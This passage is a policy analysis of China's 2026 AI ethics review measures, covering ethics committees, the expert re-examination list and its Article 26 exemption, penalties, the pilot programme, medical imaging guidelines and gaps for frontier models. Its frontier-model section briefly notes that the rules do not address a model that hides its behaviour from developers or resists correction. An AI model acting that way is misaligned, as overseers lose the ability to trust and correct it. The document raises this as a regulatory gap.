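In-house review still has reasonable arguments in its favour. *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025), a commentary in the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News, argues that a committee's guidance, supervision and training can make ethics part of an organisation's structure and working processes. An in-house committee can also advise engineers before they choose their data, and it may notice changes that an outside reviewer would see only at the next follow-up. This helps most when management wants the advice, and does little when a company is determined to get approval.

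Expert re-examination is the strongest check on such a company because the panel's members come from outside the original committee. But the company's own committee decides whether a project is on the list, so a committee under pressure could avoid the outside panel by finding that a system was not autonomous enough to be on it.

Published commentary on the draft was mostly favourable. Merits & Tree welcomed the re-examination list and regular follow-up as stronger supervision of projects already under way. The Xinmin commentary, which appeared a month after the consultation closed, was also supportive. MIIT does not appear to have published the comments it received or any replies, so it is unclear whether anyone raised the independence of committees. Article 11 of the 2026 Measures removed one conflict of interest by forbidding the same service centre from carrying out both the first review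 of a project and its re-examination, which the draft would have allowed.

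## The 2026 measures and their first months in practice

The final text came about seven months after the draft and kept its 37 articles. The title changed from AI ethics "management services" (管理服务) to "review and services" (审查与服务). Ten departments issued the final text instead of eleven. Most of the other changes are small, and a few are easy to miss in English because the translations differ.

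### Who needs a committee

Article 9 requires organisations that carry out AI research and development to set up an ethics committee "in accordance with the relevant requirements" of Article 4 of the 2023 Measures. This replaced the draft's test of "necessary prerequisites". Article 4 makes a committee compulsory only if the organisation's research involves an ethically sensitive field.

Geopolitechs is wrong to claim in its commentary that all universities, research institutions and companies engaged in AI development must have an ethics committee. Its own translation of Article 9 includes the reference to Article 4. That reference would add very little if it only concerned how to staff and fund a committee, because Article 9 itself covers staff, offices and funding. Article 12 also sets out where an organisation without a committee should take its projects, which suggests that the drafters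 expected some organisations not to have one.

Suppose a small company makes navigation software for warehouse robots. A robot could injure a worker, so a new project may well need an ethics review. If the company's research is not in a sensitive field, it can commission a service centre instead of forming a committee. The 2026 Measures do not define "sensitive" either, so the company still has to judge whether its field is sensitive.

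### Other changes from the draft

The draft listed five points for reviewers. The last combined staff qualifications with the project's social value and its balance of risk and benefit. Article 15 of the final measures has six headings. Value and risk now come first, under human well-being, and qualifications come under accountability. The new heading, privacy, covers the collection, storage and use of data as well as research into new data technologies.

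Some criteria became softer between the draft and the final Measures. The draft, in CSET's translation, called for developers to improve the completeness and diversity of their data. The Chinese text of the 2026 Measures tells reviewers to check whether the standards for selecting training data are reasonable. A hospital that trained a model mostly on city patients might pass by giving a good reason for its choice. The draft also called for records that would identify the responsible party when something went wrong, whereas the final text calls only for full traceability.

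The general principles in Article 3 no longer include respect for intellectual property. A committee therefore has no explicit reason to ask whether a developer had permission to train on copyrighted books, although copyright law still applies.

One of the possible review decisions is 修改后再审, "revise and review again", which requires a project team to make changes and then wait for a second review. MIIT's explainer in China Electronics News uses the same Chinese phrase. Geopolitechs mistranslates it as "approval after modification", which could mislead a team into thinking it can start work once it has made the changes.

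A province may entrust re-examination to a service centre, but a centre may not re-examine a project it has already reviewed. If the province's only centre carried out the first review, the province must organise the re-examination panel some other way. The final measures also give provinces more discretion over whether to write detailed local rules, which they "shall" do in CSET's translation of the draft but "may" (可) do under the final Article 34.

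### The exemption from expert re-examination

Article 26 lets some projects on the re-examination list skip the expert panel. To qualify, a project must be in an area the government already regulates through registration, filing or licensing, such as recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI. That system must also make ethics compliance a condition for approval or part of its supervision.

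The "or" is an interpretation, because the Chinese text separates the two phrases with a listing comma, which can mean "and" or "or". CSET's translation of the draft, which had much the same exemption, uses "and", while Geopolitechs uses "or" for the final version. "Or" makes better sense because Article 26 expressly includes filing, which is formally a registration, not a permit.

For example, a company might plan a chatbot for the general public that discusses the news and helps users write social media posts. The chatbot could affect public order, so it needs an ethics review. Article 26 does not waive the first review, which the company's committee or a service centre carries out as usual.

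The committee must then decide whether the re-examination list covers the chatbot. Suppose it decides that the list does, because a popular chatbot that discusses politics could plausibly mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness. The company would normally apply to the province for a panel. But it must also file the chatbot with the internet regulator as a generative AI service, and the rules for these services require respect for social morality and ethics. The company can therefore argue that Article 26 applies and go ahead without the panel.

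This probably works, but it replaces the expert panel with a filing check that may be less thorough. The panel would examine the committee's reasoning about this chatbot, while the scrutiny at filing depends on what the regulator asks for. Geopolitechs writes that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. None of the 37 articles requires this, so the requirement would have to come from the filing rules or the regulator's practice. If the regulator does read the committee's report, skipping the panel reduces scrutiny only slightly.

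Timing is a bigger problem because an ethics review is supposed to happen before development, while filing concerns a service that is close to launch or already available. Article 26 does not specify whether the exemption requires a completed filing or only a product that will need one later. If a later filing is enough, a team could spend a year building the chatbot with only its own committee's approval. The article also does not specify who decides whether the exemption applies.

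The exemption covers only the panel. The chatbot is still on the list, so it must still be registered and undergo more frequent follow-up reviews.

Little of the public-opinion category is left for the panels, because the large news feeds, video platforms and chatbots that reach hundreds of millions of people generally have to file with the internet regulator. The remaining projects are mostly systems not offered to the Chinese public, such as a university experiment on which AI-written arguments change people's political views, or a chatbot built in China only for foreign users.

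The exemption could also apply to the other two categories. A companion app with a strong effect on its users' emotions might qualify through its filing as a generative AI service. Hospital software might qualify through medical device licensing if the licence depended on ethics requirements, since the areas listed in Article 26 are only examples.

According to MIIT's explainer, the reason for Article 26 is to reduce companies' compliance burden. This is a good reason when the panel and the regulator would ask the same questions, but a weaker one for a risk like emotional dependence, which a regulator looking mainly for illegal content could overlook.

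### What the penalty article allows

The 2026 Measures carry the document number of a joint ministerial notice (工信部联科〔2026〕75号), not a ministerial order. Like the 2023 Measures, they are therefore a normative document and cannot create their own penalties. Article 32 instead refers to other laws for penalties. The draft named only the Science and Technology Progress Law, and the final text adds the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

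The additions are weaker than they look, because each of these laws punishes only breaches of its own rules. For example, a company might train a diagnostic model on patient records it had no right to use, and also skip the ethics review. Article 66 of the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases. But the company would be fined for misusing the records, and it would be just as liable if its ethics committee had approved the project.

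Article 28 of the Data Security Law requires data processing and research into new data technologies to conform to social morality and ethics. However, the fines in Article 45 for neglecting data security duties do not apply to violations of Article 28.

Suppose a company with lawfully obtained data builds a system for political persuasion and skips review by both the committee and the panel. The three added laws would be of little help to the authority, which would probably have to use Article 112 of the Science and Technology Progress Law and argue that starting without approval violates scientific ethics. It could point out that the 2023 Measures, which still apply where the new rules have no provision, list both omissions as violations.

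Article 31 requires authorities and organisations to maintain channels for reporting violations, but does not mention protection for people who report. Local regulations, which can set fines, could go further. Several cities and provinces are working on AI regulations, and 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes this work as scouting the way for future AI safety rules.

### The pilot programme

In May 2026, MIIT announced a pilot of the system, starting in the provincial-level regions that host national zones for AI industrial innovation, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou are among the cities with such zones. The report named algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as growing risks.

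SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, reports in *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* that MIIT issued the pilot notice on 9 May and gave provinces until 20 May to nominate one or two cities each and submit their plans. The pilot was due to run from 1 June to 30 November.

Provinces had to refine their review rules, and cities had to coordinate their departments, help set up ethics committees and build service centres. Organisations without a committee would go to the local centre. The pilot therefore pushes cities to create the centres that are optional under Article 11.

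The cities were also to carry out reviews, using existing guidelines on ethics risk assessment and generative AI. MIIT wanted this experience to produce more than five standards, a database of risk cases and technical tools for reviewers. Provincial authorities had to conduct at least three expert re-examinations, and MIIT would use the findings to help update the list.

Three re-examinations are enough to test the paperwork but hardly enough to settle what counts as "highly autonomous" or which systems can mobilise public opinion, even if each province does three. The low minimum may also mean that MIIT expected few projects to reach a panel, which would be consistent with broad use of Article 26.

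MIIT planned to check progress every month and to evaluate the cities on their final reports. Successful regions would receive publicity, favourable policies and funding. This encourages cities to set up committees and centres quickly, but also to report that everything went well. The number of projects that committees refused or sent back would be more informative than the number of new committees.

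On 26 August Xin Guobin, a vice-minister of MIIT, told a press conference that the ministry was organising AI ethics review and services in several cities. According to the newspaper 成都商报, he did not name the cities or give the number of committees or completed reviews. As of early December, MIIT does not appear to have published a list of the cities or any results, though the pilot was due to end only days ago.

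Outside the government, the social app company Soul set up an AI ethics and governance committee in June, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026). One of the AI uses that prompted this was emotional companionship, which is also one of the risks behind the pilot. The committee may have the power to approve or refuse projects, as Article 9 requires, or it may only advise.

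央视新闻's *伦理协同规则 中国人工智能治理走在最前沿* (2026) reports that version 2.0 of Yijian (一鉴), an AI system for ethics reviews, launched in July. The new version covers AI ethics, with a focus on medical uses. It could help a small committee spot missing documents or recall the relevant rules, but the members would still have to vote on the decision.

### Guidelines for medical imaging

Medical imaging AI, which analyses CT, MRI and ultrasound scans to help doctors find disease, has its own guidelines. The medical ethics subcommittee of the national science and technology ethics committee wrote them, and MOST announced them on 28 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026).

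The guidelines' six principles resemble the criteria in the 2026 Measures, but some of their requirements are more concrete. Researchers must obtain informed consent, and participants can withdraw their authorisation at any time. Doctors must make the final decision, so nobody may use the system's output as a final diagnosis. The guidelines also forbid researchers from exaggerating a model's performance and call for reducing diagnostic bias caused by unbalanced training samples.

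A committee can check most of this fairly easily by reading the consent form and asking who signs the diagnosis. Withdrawal is harder to check, because deleting a scan from a database does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. The committee would need to ask in advance how the developer would handle this.

The rule on doctors also affects expert re-examination. An imaging system that only advises a doctor is hard to describe as highly autonomous, so a project that follows the guidelines will probably fall outside that category on the list. In practice, though, the doctor may not really make the decision, because a radiologist who has two minutes for each scan may simply accept whatever the system suggests.

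### Assessments of the rules

Comment in the state press has been favourable. Wei Yiming, an expert on industry and information technology, called the Measures an "important extension, refinement and improvement" of China's science ethics system (Yao, 2026, *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*). This fairly describes the text, which is more specific about AI than the 2023 Measures.

Geopolitechs compares the new system to the regulation of medicines, because reviewers continue to monitor a project after approving it. The comparison is useful for the follow-up reviews but misleading about who gives approval. A drug company needs state approval, whereas most AI developers need approval only from their own committee or a service centre they have commissioned.

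The quality of review therefore depends heavily on the committees. 张 (2026) reports in *AI与伦理* that their ability varies widely, according to Liu Junrong, who studies medical ethics at Guangzhou Medical University. Liu wants every committee to include specialists in the technology under review, or at least to consult independent ones, and warns that recognising another institution's review does not remove the need for review. These comments concern medicine, where committees have existed for decades. AI companies are starting with much less experience, and the 2026 Measures also let partners in a joint project recognise each other's reviews.

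Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made a broader criticism in November 2026 at the first annual conference of the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics. In Jiang's view, there is plenty of consensus on science ethics but too little action. Ethical principles are hard to apply because they lack concrete standards (具体衡量标准), and technology changes faster than the rules. 刘 (2026), in *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*, reports that Jiang wants markets, society and citizens to share in governance, while the government takes charge of the most important prohibitions.

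Article 15 has this weakness because it leaves each committee to decide what counts as "reasonable" data selection or "sufficient" privacy protection. The standards from the pilot could help if they contain specific tests, such as a maximum difference in error rates between groups of patients. Some vagueness is unavoidable, since no single error rate would suit both a cancer test and a film recommendation. But a committee under pressure from management would find it easier to refuse a project that had failed a published test.

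### General-purpose frontier models

The Measures do not mention frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) or set a threshold of computing power or capability. Developing one can still fall under Article 2, because a model that helps users with chemistry, medicine and programming may create risks for health and public order. The developer would then need a first review.

The application form is poorly suited to frontier models. Article 12 requires applicants to describe the expected fields of use and the ethical risks of the "expected application" (预期应用). The draft also covered misuse and abuse. That omission matters little for a film recommendation system, but many of the gravest risks of a frontier model come from uses its developer does not intend, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. A careful committee can still ask about these risks, since Article 15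 lists only the main points of a review, but a developer that left them out could argue that its application was complete.

The criteria on control, which include robust design, user intervention and emergency plans, are similarly limited. They are sensible safeguards against accidents but offer less protection when the danger comes from the user, and they do not specifically address a model that hides its behaviour from its developers or resists correction. No article requires testing for dangerous capabilities before further training or release.

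The re-examination list only partly covers frontier models. A public chatbot could count as a system that mobilises public opinion, but Article 26 would probably exempt it. An AI agent that runs a power station would count as a highly autonomous system in a setting with safety risks. A general agent that can write software, control a computer and carry out research has no particular setting, so its developer could argue that the list does not cover it. A model that a company uses only for its own research might also fall outside all three categories.

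Open models are a further difficulty. Xin told the August press conference that Chinese open-source models had become the first choice of more and more users worldwide. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can modify and run their own copies. A committee can order the developer to suspend its project but cannot recall those copies, so the review before release matters most.

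MIIT and MOST could close some of these gaps without a new law, because Article 21 allows them to change the list at any time. They could add models above a certain capability level and require the panel to examine the results of misuse tests. They would also need to limit Article 26 for these models, or developers of public chatbots could still skip the panel.
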